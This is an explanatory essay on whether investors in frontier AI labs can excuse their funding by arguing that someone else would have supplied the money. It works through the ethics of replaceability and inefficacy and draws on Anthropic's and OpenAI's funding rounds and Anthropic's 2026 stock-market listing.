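# "Someone else would have funded it": replaceability as a defence for investors in frontier AI labs

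## What does the investor's defence claim?

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind has a rich parent company, while Anthropic and OpenAI have grown with money from outside investors, some of whom believe that the technology could end in catastrophe. When people ask these investors why they still fund it, they often answer that the lab would have had the money anyway. Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of Anthropic, has given this answer.

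The replaceability defence is the claim that an investor is not responsible, or is less responsible, because someone else would have supplied the same money. The reasoning is much older than AI. Philosophers have studied it in cases about weapons scientists, clothing manufacturers and motorists, and most of what they have learned applies to shareholders.

### How a lab raises money

Frontier labs commit to spending far ahead of their income, mostly on computing, and investors cover the gap. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed $750 billion of computing commitments when it filed to go public. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, puts OpenAI's chip and data-centre commitments at more than $665 billion, against annualized revenue of about $50 billion.

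In a venture round, a private company creates new shares and sells them at a negotiated price to investors it chooses. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion this way at a "post-money" valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new cash. The buyers together therefore received a little under 7% of the company. Four investment firms led the round, and many other investors joined, including hedge funds and Singapore's state investment companies.

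Corporate partners usually sell the lab something as well as investing in it, so a fund that brings only cash can say "someone else would have paid" more easily than a chip-maker can. In March, OpenAI (2026) closed a $122 billion round at a valuation of $852 billion. Amazon had agreed to invest $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese group SoftBank $30 billion each, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Together, the three accounted for about 90% of the round. Amazon and Nvidia also supply OpenAI with computing, so some of what they invest can come back to them as sales. Of Amazon's money, $35 billion depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Other investors provided the remaining $12 billion or so, including more than $3 billion from individuals who bought through their banks.

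A lab can also list on a stock exchange and sell shares to anyone, as Anthropic did in November 2026. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic said it would receive nothing from the shares that existing holders were selling. A lab receives the money only when investors buy newly issued shares, which is called a primary purchase; in a secondary purchase, the money goes to the existing holder. The defence matters most for primary purchases, where the investor's cash clearly goes to the lab.

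### Why funding one might be wrong

Much of the case against funding the labs comes from people who run them or work for them. Anthropic warned prospective shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) sets this warning beside an estimate by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chance of AI destroying humanity is between 10% and 25%. A prospectus is weak evidence on its own, because companies list every risk they can think of to avoid being sued over an omission.

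Statements by the labs' own staff are harder to dismiss. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed then supported parts of his accusation. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (roughly, how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that concern among employees increases with seniority. Two months earlier, more than 1,300 employees across the frontier labs had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated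 AI development.

Some observers doubt the warnings. Critics quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) suspected the two chief executives of seeking public favour and shaping the rules to suit themselves. Both companies were preparing to go public at the time. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering. The suspicion about motives is more plausible for a chief executive whose company is about to sell shares than for a researcher who quits.

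The worry is that capital buys compute, compute makes models more capable, and capability may outpace safety. OpenAI said in its funding announcement that more compute drives more intelligent models, and sold the round partly on that basis. Anthropic conceded to investors, as Mills noted, that its models' capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop and put in place the matching safety measures. The same capital also pays for safety work, which Anthropic listed first among the uses of its May round, so the net effect of an extra dollar is open to dispute.

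Many investors think the net effect is good. Anthropic's founders wrote to prospective shareholders that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) described the company as presenting the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. OpenAI argued that its funding would spread the gains from AI more widely. An investor who accepts either company's argument does not need the replaceability defence. Such an investor should hope the defence fails, because they would want their money to have helped the labs do good. Someone who shares Sacks's view of the danger does not need the defence either.

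So the question arises only for an investor who accepts that the lab may be imposing a catastrophic risk on people who never agreed to it, and who buys the shares anyway.

### The argument, step by step

In an invented case, a frontier lab valued at $1 trillion sells $10 billion of new shares. One hundred investors buy $100 million each, and the lab turns away another 500 orders of the same size, so orders total $60 billion. One of the hundred thinks the lab's work could well end in disaster. This investor has supplied 1% of the round and owns 0.01% of the company. The scale is realistic, since the OpenAI round that Deutscher described in November 2026 had brought in a reported $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, with up to $9 billion more to come.

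The investor's defence runs as follows.

1. *Empirical premise.* Had this investor stayed out, others would have supplied the same $100 million.
2. *Causal premise.* So the investment changed nothing about what the lab did or how much risk it imposed.
3. *Moral premise.* A person is not responsible for an outcome that their act did not change.
4. *Conclusion.* So the investor is not responsible for the harm, or the risk of harm, to which the lab's work leads.

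The empirical premise is about what would have happened had the investor not invested, which nobody can observe directly. The 500 rejected orders look like strong evidence for it. The premise can also be partly true. If others would have put up only $90 million, staying out would have cost the lab $10 million, so the investor has a defence for most of the money but not the rest.

The causal premise requires more than this. The replacement money would have to arrive at the same price and time, and the investor's name on the list would have to have persuaded nobody else to buy, lend or take a job. It would also have to make no difference who holds the shares. That last condition is often met, since a small holder has little say. At Anthropic, for instance, a company owned by the co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, and a separate trust can elect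 a majority of the board, so replacing one holder of 0.01% with another would hardly change how the lab behaves.

Philosophers argue most about the moral premise. Act-consequentialists, who hold that whether an act is right depends entirely on the difference it makes to outcomes, readily accept it. Many other people accept it only some of the time. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, traced the problem to two intuitions that most of us hold: that we ought to join collective efforts to make things better, and that whether we ought to do something depends heavily on the difference it would make. For example, an investor may well rely on the second intuition when buying shares in a lab and on the first when voting.

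### Two defences that sound alike

An investor who says "My money made no difference" can mean that someone else would have paid, which is the replaceability defence. The investor can also mean that $100 million is too small a part of a trillion-dollar company to affect anything, whether or not anyone would have replaced it. This is the inefficacy defence, and investors often conflate the two.

Venkatesh illustrated replaceability with a story by the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, a scientist, can take a job in chemical-weapons research. He believes that nobody should do such work, but he knows that if he declines, another scientist will accept. George's research might have large effects on the world, but his taking the job makes no difference, because equivalent research would go ahead without him. Venkatesh called such cases pre-emption.

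The standard example of inefficacy comes from Derek Parfit, in a version by Julia Nefsky. Ten thousand men lie in a desert, painfully thirsty, and ten thousand people nearby each have a pint of water. They can pour their pints into a cart that will distribute the water equally among the men. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, about a drop, which seems too little for him to feel. If one person keeps their pint, nobody else is waiting to replace it, so the contribution seems to make no difference only because it is so small. A polluter can say the same of a small contribution to a harm.

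Changing the numbers in the running case shows that the two arguments are separate. Without the 500 rejected orders, the lab would raise $9.9 billion instead of $10 billion if the investor stayed out. The investor could no longer plead replaceability, but could still say that a lab with 1% less new money would have done the same things. If the rejected orders were still there and a single investor bought the entire round, that investor could not call its $10 billion negligible, but could still plead replaceability because $50 billion of other orders were waiting.

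The difference matters because a good reply to one defence may not answer the other. Several philosophers answer the inefficacy defence by appealing to thresholds. A chicken farm, for example, might expand only when sales rise by twenty-five birds. Most purchases would then have no effect and an occasional one would have a large effect, so each would make an expected difference, which is the sum of its possible effects weighted by their probabilities. Nefsky doubts that such thresholds exist in cases like the desert. Venkatesh left that dispute open and pointed out that the threshold reply doesn't apply to George in any case. Someone will certainly fill the post, so George's acceptance does not make the research more likely, and the expected difference is zero. But if the other scientist might also refuse, George's acceptance again carries some expected harm, unless something offsets it,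 such as the chance that the other scientist would have pursued more dangerous research.

Some writers on climate change have blurred the same distinction. Venkatesh complained that they use the word "overdetermination" for both tiny emissions and replaceable ones, and that critics have misread and dismissed their arguments as a result. Under a cap-and-trade scheme, in which firms buy permits to pollute, someone who cuts their emissions by a tonne may just free a permit for another firm. The same would be true of a million tonnes, so emissions can be replaceable without being tiny.

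Marks wrote that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors, which amounts to saying that the lab itself is replaceable. The investor makes the narrower claim that this lab would have raised the same money from someone else. Either claim could be true without the other, since a lab with no serious rival might still attract many investors, and a lab with many rivals might struggle to find a backer.

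### What the defence is supposed to prove

"Not responsible" is vague, and investors who use the defence may want any of four conclusions from it.

The defence's boldest claim is that buying the shares was permissible, so there is nothing to excuse. For an act-consequentialist, this follows almost directly from the empirical and causal premises. If the purchase made nothing worse and earned the investor a return, perhaps one they then gave away, it is hard to see what was wrong with it.

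An investor might instead claim to be blameless, which is compatible with having done wrong. Suppose the lab's bankers had invented the 500 extra orders. The money was needed after all, so the empirical premise is false, but an investor who made honest enquiries and was deceived has a good excuse. Conversely, someone who buys believing that the round will collapse without them, and does not care what follows, may later learn that hundreds of others were waiting to buy. The purchase changed nothing, but this discovery does little to improve our judgement of the buyer's character. Blame depends heavily on what the investor believed at the time, and other buyers whom the investor never asked about cannot have been a reason for buying.

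The claim that an investor is *less* to blame than a sole backer whose refusal would have ended the round is more modest and easier to defend. One can think that the hundredth investor in an oversubscribed sale (one with more orders than shares) did something wrong, but less serious than what the sole backer did. Partial replacement might be enough to support this conclusion, whereas the claim to have changed nothing is true only if the whole $100 million would have come from elsewhere.

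Last, the investor may claim to have no duty to compensate those the lab harms or to help prevent the harm. This does not follow from being blameless. A guest who trips and breaks a vase may owe the host a new one without deserving any blame. The political theorist Iris Marion Young made a similar point about the global clothing industry, where a manufacturer that treated its workers better would lose its orders to a harsher rival. On Venkatesh's account, Young was reluctant to blame people for acts that made no difference but still wanted to say that they had obligations to change the system. The investor also has gains on the shares that would otherwise have gone to another buyer, even though that buyer would have supplied the same $100 million to the lab.

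With frontier AI, repair would have to come mostly in advance. Nolan reported that Anthropic told prospective shareholders the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. After human extinction, there would be nobody left to compensate. An investor who owes repair for such a risk would have to spend money or effort now on making the catastrophe less likely.

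## Would another investor have supplied the money?

The defence assumes that another investor would have supplied the money, an assumption that holds much better for some labs and years than for others. In November 2026 Anthropic had more buyers than it needed for a share sale of more than $90 billion, while OpenAI was struggling to fill a $20 billion round.

### What a replacement has to supply

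A full replacement would give the same lab the same amount of cash, at the same time and on the same terms. The replacement rate, r, is the fraction of the investor's money that others would have supplied. If I is the sum invested, F₁ the total that the lab raised and F₀ the total it would have raised without this investor, then

r = 1 − (F₁ − F₀) / I

In the running case, F₁ is $10 billion and I is $100 million. If other investors would have supplied only $90 million of that $100 million, r is 0.9. If they would have replaced all of it, r is 1, and if they would have replaced none of it, r is 0. It could be negative if the investor's refusal scared others off.

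Replacement depends on whether the other investors would have bought more shares, or whether the lab had turned away somebody who would have taken the vacant place. "Someone would have invested" is true of nearly every round a frontier lab has held, but it does not show that r is 1. In the running case, the other 99 investors would have bought their shares either way, so their presence in the round is no evidence of replacement.

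The replacement money might also come late. A six-month wait for the $100 million matters if the danger depends on how fast the lab moves. Or the new backer might want a lower price, a seat on the board or a promise that the lab will buy its chips. In either case, someone else would have paid, but r, measured at the date and on the terms of the original sale, would be below 1.

### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

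The best recent evidence for the defence is Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO). On 10 November the company offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, and by the end of that day investors had ordered about twice that number. *Anthropic IPO orders near 7 times supply, beating SpaceX's pace* (Dina, 2026) reports that orders reached six times the supply by 12 November and close to seven times by 15 November. *Anthropic's IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that bankers warned that existing backers would get priority and some buyers would get less than they expected.

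The banks then enlarged the sale to 980 million shares and priced them at $83, above the advertised range, which brought the total to $81.3 billion. They also had an option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price, and Anthropic announced on 20 November that they had used all of it. This raised the total to $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company. Seven chip and cloud companies bought a further $26 billion of shares privately, also at $83. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, about 17% above the offer price, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

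In a sale of this kind, the banks collect orders, and then the company and the banks fix one price and one number of shares. The company receives the price times the number of shares sold, whoever buys them. If the price is low enough that orders exceed supply, the banks have to ration the shares. An investor who withdraws leaves more shares for buyers whose orders the banks had cut back. Those buyers pay the same $83 a share, so the company receives the same amount.

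If the price were so high that orders exactly matched the supply, an investor's withdrawal would leave some shares unsold, and the company would have to lower the price a little to attract another buyer. Companies often avoid that position deliberately. The Straits Times noted that some set cautious terms at the start, hoping that strong demand will push up the final price and support the shares once trading begins. At the first day's closing price, the shares Anthropic sold would have fetched about $15.6 billion more than it received for them.

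Similarly, the invented lab could lose 500 of its 600 would-be investors and still fill the round, provided the remaining orders were genuine.

Replacement in Anthropic's sale was probably still not quite complete. The banks look at the orders when they decide how many shares to sell and at what price, and strong orders helped the sale grow by about $17 billion between the first terms and the pricing. A single $100 million order would very rarely change that decision, but it could. Banks also turned away institutions from mainland China and Hong Kong, partly because of US defence-trade rules, as Dina reported, so those institutions' orders could not have replaced anyone else's.

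### How much of the queue was real?

In *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth* (2026), Paul Kedrosky, an investor who writes about finance, argued that reported orders for six or seven times the shares on offer are "almost meaningless" as a measure of real demand. The banks decide how many shares to offer, help set the price, solicit the orders, allocate the shares and then leak the result to the press. Institutions ask for more than they want because they expect to receive only part of it, and their orders aren't binding. Kedrosky himself once bid for the whole of Facebook's IPO. In his view, an IPO without excess orders doesn't go ahead at all.

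Some investors do pad their orders. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, attributed about $400 billion of the orders to institutions and close to $100 billion to individuals, and warned that fund managers inflate their requests. Before the sale closed, some investors were offering part of their expected allocation to others for a fee, which suggests that they had asked for more than they wanted to hold. But the buyers in those deals were willing to pay extra for the shares, so the deals are also evidence of more buyers outside the order book.

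Nobody can tell from the order book alone how much investors padded their orders. They ordered a little over $5 of shares for every $1 of shares that Anthropic finally sold. If they really wanted only a quarter of what they ordered, real demand was about $125 billion. That exceeds the amount sold by more than $30 billion, which is enough to replace a $100 million investor over 300 times. If they wanted less than about 19% of what they ordered, there was no excess demand.

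The banks' decisions and the buyers' purchases are better evidence. Ehsan thought the decision to enlarge the sale and raise the price was a stronger signal than the orders, because banks usually do both only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. Ehsan also suggested watching the banks' option to buy extra shares. Banks in an IPO typically sell more shares than the basic offer contains. If the price then falls below the offer price, they can buy the extra shares more cheaply in the market, so they have little reason to use the option. Anthropic's banks had used it in full by the second day. On the first day, people who had missed out or wanted more shares paid well above $83.

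Kedrosky's objection means that nobody should take "seven times" literally, but it doesn't undermine the argument above. For each investor, the defence needs only one replacement at $83, and there almost certainly was one.

The objection is stronger when investors look further ahead. Kedrosky cited a 2008 paper on 256 Hong Kong IPOs of the 1990s. The most heavily subscribed IPOs rose by an average of 60% on the first day, while those with the least demand fell by 6.7%. Over twelve months of later trading, the popular group lost 11.3% and the unpopular group gained 24.8%. The first-day figures mildly support the defence, because heavy subscription did coincide with buyers willing to pay more than the offer price. The later losses are a reason not to assume that enthusiasm in one sale will last until the next.

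Excess orders also depend on the price, and a company can often attract them by asking for less. The IPO price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, below the $2 trillion that some had first expected. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued the company at roughly $2 trillion, but the price fell within hours. The excess orders are therefore evidence that Anthropic could have replaced one buyer at $83, but they are little evidence of whether it could have done so at $110.

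### Anthropic's early rounds

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021, eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Tallinn led the round, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, took part. Both were also large donors to AI safety work. With so few backers and so little public interest in AI companies, individual investors seem to have mattered in this case.

Tallinn disagrees, arguing that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He thinks that in most of the ways history could have gone, venture capital funds would have financed Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who had left OpenAI. He thinks Anthropic's founders might even have got a better price. In his view, they chose other backers because they did not want the venture funds' profit motive to play a large part in their early strategy.

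Critics answer that Anthropic would have had a harder start without Tallinn and Moskovitz, especially if the wider AI safety community had also withheld its support. Some of that argument concerns the endorsement that came with the money. The two sides are closer on the money itself, since one critic accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars from venture funds at the time.

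Tallinn is probably right that the founders could have raised as much without him, although he is defending his own decision and the claim can't be tested. His case is weaker on whether the money would have come on similar terms. If the founders avoided venture funds because of the pressure those funds would bring, money from venture funds was an imperfect substitute for Tallinn's. The founders might have taken less of it, or taken it and run the company differently. The comparison with other OpenAI offshoots is also less useful for those that raised money after ChatGPT, when investors were much keener on AI.

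The next round is a harder test of whether other investors would have supplied the money. In April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, supplied $500 million of this, or 86%. To replace FTX, the other investors would have had to invest another $500 million, more than six times the $80 million they put in, or Anthropic would have needed another backer of the same size. FTX also accepted non-voting shares, which another backer might have refused.

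For FTX, r is unlikely to have been close to 1 in spring 2022, but it may have been much higher over a longer period. In May 2023, Anthropic raised $450 million in a round led by Spark Capital, an ordinary venture firm. ChatGPT had changed the market by then, so this is weak evidence of what was possible in 2022, but it does suggest that other investors might have filled a gap left by FTX after a year or so.

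### OpenAI and the limits of abundance

Capital for AI is now far more plentiful. Anthropic raised nearly a thousand times as much from its listing and concurrent private sale as from its first round. Between March and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI together announced roughly $315 billion of new investment, though $35 billion of Amazon's money was conditional.

Much of this came from a few very large buyers. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced that Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank had committed their share of the company's round by February, with financial investors still to join. Had Amazon withheld its $50 billion, the smaller investors, who supplied about $12 billion, would have had to put in about five times as much to replace it. A fund that withheld $100 million from the same round would have been far easier to replace. Two investors in one sale can therefore have very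 different values of r.

Later in the year OpenAI had trouble finding even the smaller investors. There were early signs of this in the secondary market. Oninvest's *Investors lost interest in OpenAI shares on the secondary market* reported that in April the founder of one trading platform said sellers could find no buyers for at least $600 million of OpenAI shares, while $2 billion was waiting to go into Anthropic. That was one intermediary's view, but Fortune (2026) heard much the same from several market sources in September.

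That month OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026) reported that by the end of October some investors had cut their commitments during a fall in AI shares, and the company had reduced its target to about $20 billion. In early December, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI was struggling to raise even that much at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI had also postponed its stock-market listing from 2026 to the first half of 2027.

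OpenAI had raised about $11 billion for its funding round and had given investors more time to commit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, a financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing backers, and none of the adviser's wealthy clients wanted to take part. This was a change for OpenAI, which since ChatGPT's release had generally had little trouble raising more than it asked for, as Landymore (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

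Unlike the invented lab, OpenAI did not have 500 orders waiting. The round still had $9 billion unfilled, so anyone else who wanted shares at that price could already have bought them. If an investor had refused to put in $100 million, the round would probably have been $100 million smaller, at least for a while. Even if an investor could truthfully have said "they would have had the money anyway" about an earlier OpenAI round, they could not safely say it about this one.

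OpenAI had other ways to fill the gap. It could press existing backers for more, and Kitson named SoftBank and the venture firm Sequoia among the expected contributors. It could also cut the price again, as some analysts thought it might have to, or wait for the listing. Borrowing was less attractive because the company had no official credit rating and would struggle to get cheap loans. So r for a refusal in November might be close to 0 at first and rise over the following year. The missing $9 billion is roughly two months of OpenAI's operating losses, which are about $13.5 billion a quarter, so a delay could affect what the company can afford to do.

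An investor who worries about AI in general, rather than one company, should also ask where the replacement money comes from. One backer of both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that OpenAI was the biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO. Suppose an investor refuses $100 million of Anthropic's shares, and the buyer who takes them would otherwise have put the money into OpenAI. Anthropic loses nothing, so r is 1 for Anthropic. But OpenAI is $100 million short, and unless someone replaces that money too, the frontier labs together have less. If the buyer would otherwise have held government bonds, the labs as a group lose nothing. Investors who use the defence rarely say which case they have in mind, and they cannot tell which one applies from a single company's order book.

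### Estimates of the replacement rate

Nobody has measured r for any of these sales. The ranges below are judgements about how much cash would have reached the same lab within about three months, at roughly the same price, if the investor had refused. They leave out any effect the investor's name had on other people.

| Investor and sale | r (judgement) | Cash missing per $100 million refused | Main reason |
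|---|---|---|---|
| Lead backer, Anthropic's first round, 2021 | 0.5 to 0.9 | $10–50 million | Venture funds were probably interested, but the founders preferred other backers |
| FTX, Anthropic's second round, 2022 | 0.2 to 0.6 | $40–80 million | One investor supplied 86% of the round |
| Amazon, OpenAI's round of early 2026 | 0.2 to 0.6 | $40–80 million | The sum was about four times what all the smaller investors supplied |
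| Fund with $100 million, same OpenAI round | 0.7 to 0.95 | $5–30 million | OpenAI could usually raise more than it sought, but there was no public order book |
| Fund with $100 million, Anthropic's listing, November 2026 | 0.97 to 1 | $0–3 million | Buyers went short of shares at $83 and paid more the next day |
| Fund with $100 million, OpenAI's unfilled round, late 2026 | 0 to 0.4 | $60–100 million | Places were still open, and new money came slowly |
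| Investor in the running case | 0.95 to 1 | $0–5 million | The lab turned away 500 equal orders, some of them perhaps padded |

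## Does it matter whether the shares are new or second-hand?

The estimates above concern money that a lab receives for new shares. Most people who buy into a listed company buy existing shares, directly or through a fund, and pay the previous owner. They can defend themselves more simply than by appealing to replaceability, because their money never went to the lab. That is usually true, but a lab can still benefit from demand for its existing shares.

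### Where the money goes

In a venture round, like the one in the running case, the investor's whole $100 million goes to the lab.

A stock-market listing can combine new and existing shares in one sale. Anthropic published the exact split for its November listing, in which all shares sold at $83 each. The sums are before bankers' fees.

| Seller | Shares | Proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to the public | 1,103,351,354 | $91.6 billion |
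| Existing holders, to the public | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion |
| Anthropic, privately to seven chip and cloud companies | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion |

Investors in Anthropic's public offering paid $119.5 billion, of which the company received about $117.6 billion. The only other sellers were its seven co-founders, who sold 3,378,378 shares each, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Buyers could not choose whose shares they got, so on average $97.9 million of a $100 million purchase went to the company and $2.1 million to the founders.

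Extra demand helped the company more than that average suggests. Each founder's shares would have fetched $250 million at $74, the middle of the first advertised price range, and the founders sold the same number at $83. So when the banks enlarged the offering, all the added shares were new, and Anthropic received the money for them.

Private labs also sometimes let staff sell shares, because employees may otherwise wait years to turn them into cash. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, relayed an estimate by the news site The Information that early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold about $14 billion of shares in five years. OpenAI alone had run at least eight such sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. The lab receives nothing when outside investors buy these shares, and it spends its own cash if it buys them back itself. Wilson described Anthropic's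 first staff sale, in May 2025, as a buyback.

Smaller investors often reach a private lab through a special-purpose vehicle, a shell company that pools their money and holds the shares for them. If the vehicle joins a funding round, the money goes to the lab, but if it buys from a former employee, the employee gets it. Someone who takes over another member's place in the vehicle pays only that member. The lab may not even recognise the shares being sold. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, a broker was marketing a block of its stock worth up to $500 million at 3% to 5% above the IPO price (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO is reportedly oversubscribed as founders sell $1.75bn*). Anthropic said it does not recognise transfers it has not approved.

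After a listing, investors mostly trade with one another. The first public trade in Anthropic's shares was at $111.50, and all of that money went to the seller. Novaknown could not establish who the sellers were. Some were probably IPO buyers taking a quick profit, and others may have been staff, since employees, consultants and other insiders were free to sell up to 315 million shares from the first trade. Five days later the price closed below $83, which reduced the value of shareholders' stakes but not the cash Anthropic had already raised.

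But shares bought on the stock market are sometimes new. In June, Alphabet (2026), the parent company of Google DeepMind, announced that it would raise $80 billion by selling shares, to help pay for AI computing. According to Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026), half of this was to come from an "at-the-market" programme, in which a company sells new shares on the open market from time to time. Someone who buys Alphabet shares on an ordinary trading day can't tell whether the seller is another investor or Alphabet itself.

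About $30 billion of the programme relates to taxes on employees' share awards, so it raises less money than it appears to. Morningstar's *Alphabet raises $80 billion for AI efforts* called that part an administrative change and put the amount that matters to investors at $50 billion. Still, Alphabet no longer pays for everything out of its profits. It sold $12.4 billion of stock in the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

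Index funds, which buy every company on a published list, are the most common way to own part of a lab without choosing to. Anthropic joins the Nasdaq-100, a list of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, on 21 December. More than 200 products with over $800 billion in assets track that list. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cited market estimates that they will buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. The bank JPMorgan expected more than $12 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On those figures, someone with $1,000 in such a fund would own roughly $7.50 to $15 of Anthropic. The funds will buy existing shares, so the money will go to the shareholders who sell them.

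When Anthropic sold new shares privately in November, many savers already owned a little of some of the companies that bought them, through world index funds. Caldecott (2026) pointed out in *What do investors believe about AI?* that seven companies with large AI businesses make up about a fifth of the MSCI World index, a widely used list of shares from rich countries. Four of the seven (Alphabet's Google, Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia) were among the buyers.

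### How a second-hand purchase can still help the lab

If demand for a lab's existing shares pushes up their price, the lab receives nothing at that moment, but it can sell its next batch of shares for more.

To raise a sum K at a share price p, a company has to issue K/p shares. If the price is 1% lower, it has to issue K/(0.99p) shares, about 1.01% more. Each new share dilutes the existing owners, leaving them with a smaller fraction of the company.

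Suppose the invented lab has 9.9 billion shares and raises $10 billion by selling 100 million new ones at $100 each. The earlier owners then hold 99% of the company. At $99 a share, the lab must sell about 101 million shares to raise the same amount, which leaves the earlier owners with 98.99%. The difference costs them about $100 million, but the lab still has its $10 billion and can buy just as many chips. The lower price reduces the lab's budget only if it still sells only 100 million shares, which raises $9.9 billion, or if its owners choose to raise less to limit their dilution.

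Large price changes matter much more. Anthropic's shares closed at $121.04 on 3 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). To raise another $10 billion at that price, the company would need to issue about 83 million shares, compared with 120 million at $83.

Anthropic may well want to. It had disclosed $895.4 billion of computing commitments by early November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Before the listing, it had about $131 billion on hand and had so far spent little of its investors' money, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's count (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). That cash and the proceeds of the listing add up to less than a third of the commitments. Revenue should cover much of the rest, but the company still has good reason to care how much its shares will sell for.

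Second-hand prices can affect a private lab's next round in the same way, because they give the lab and its investors a figure to bargain from. In July, private trades implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion, well above the $965 billion of its May round, and almost nobody would sell, according to *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026). The company listed at about $1.5 trillion four months later. OpenAI's shares were already hard to sell second-hand in the spring, months before its new round stalled. The second-hand trades may not have caused what followed in either case, since good or bad news about a company affects both markets.

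Labs also use shares as pay, which saves cash. An employee promised $1 million in stock gets 10,000 shares at $100 each, or 12,500 at $80, so a higher price lets the lab hire the same person with less dilution. About 5,300 Anthropic employees reportedly held $232 billion of shares when trading began (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). The average is nearly $44 million each, though early staff surely hold far more than recent recruits.

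Staff value their shares more if they can sell them, which requires buyers. Wilson treated the private sales at OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to keep people who might otherwise grow frustrated with wealth they could not touch. The sales could also lead staff to leave, since an engineer with $44 million in the bank can afford to resign. A lab can also use its shares to buy other companies, and a start-up's owners will accept them more readily if they expect to sell them at a good price.

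The last indirect route is through the sellers, who bought new shares partly because they expected to be able to resell them. Venture funds eventually have to return cash to their own investors, so they would pay less for a lab's new shares if they expected nobody to buy them later. The same is true of anyone who ordered shares in Anthropic's IPO to resell them on the first day.

Sellers may also put their proceeds into another lab. If an early backer sells $100 million of existing shares and spends $30 million of it on new shares in another lab, then $30 million of the second-hand buyer's money does reach a frontier lab. But the replacement rate applies to that investment too. If other investors would have supplied 90% of the $30 million, the second lab is only $3 million better off. Sellers also do many other things with their money, evidently including giving it to charity. Anthropic matches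 its employees' charitable donations, and Dina reported that this cost the company $2 billion in the third quarter.

### Does an efficient market cancel these effects?

Most of these routes depend on a change in the share price. If one more buyer doesn't change the price, the purchase does little for the lab.

The point came up in a discussion of "open global investment", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that companies developing human-level AI should let people and governments around the world own shares in them. A worry about the proposal is that this investment would speed up the technology. One commenter argued that countries could avoid this by buying only listed shares in highly efficient markets, and not buying in IPOs or later share offerings, because they would then change neither the share price nor the company's capital.

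In an efficient market, a company's share price already reflects what investors know about its prospects. If a new buyer pushes the price above that level, other investors sell the overpriced shares until it comes back down. The only lasting change is that the buyer owns some shares that others used to own.

This is a reasonable approximation for someone who buys a few thousand dollars' worth of a heavily traded company. It is much less convincing for countries, which might want a substantial fraction of every lab. The price would stay the same only if other investors were willing to sell them enormous numbers of shares at almost exactly the current price. Index funds raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, because they have to buy however expensive the shares look.

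Investors also need a fairly clear idea of what a company is worth before they can correct its price, and in Anthropic's case they don't seem to have one. The shares lost more than a quarter of their opening price within a week and then rose by nearly 50% in six trading days. Swings this large make it hard to believe that traders would quickly undo any effect of a single $100 million purchase, though they don't show that such a purchase would move the price for long.

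The commenter's argument fails more clearly in private markets. When almost nobody will sell, as with Anthropic in July, one determined buyer could noticeably affect the price the next buyer sees. Investors who want only second-hand shares also can't rely on avoiding announced share sales, because a listed company with an at-the-market programme may be selling new shares on any given day.

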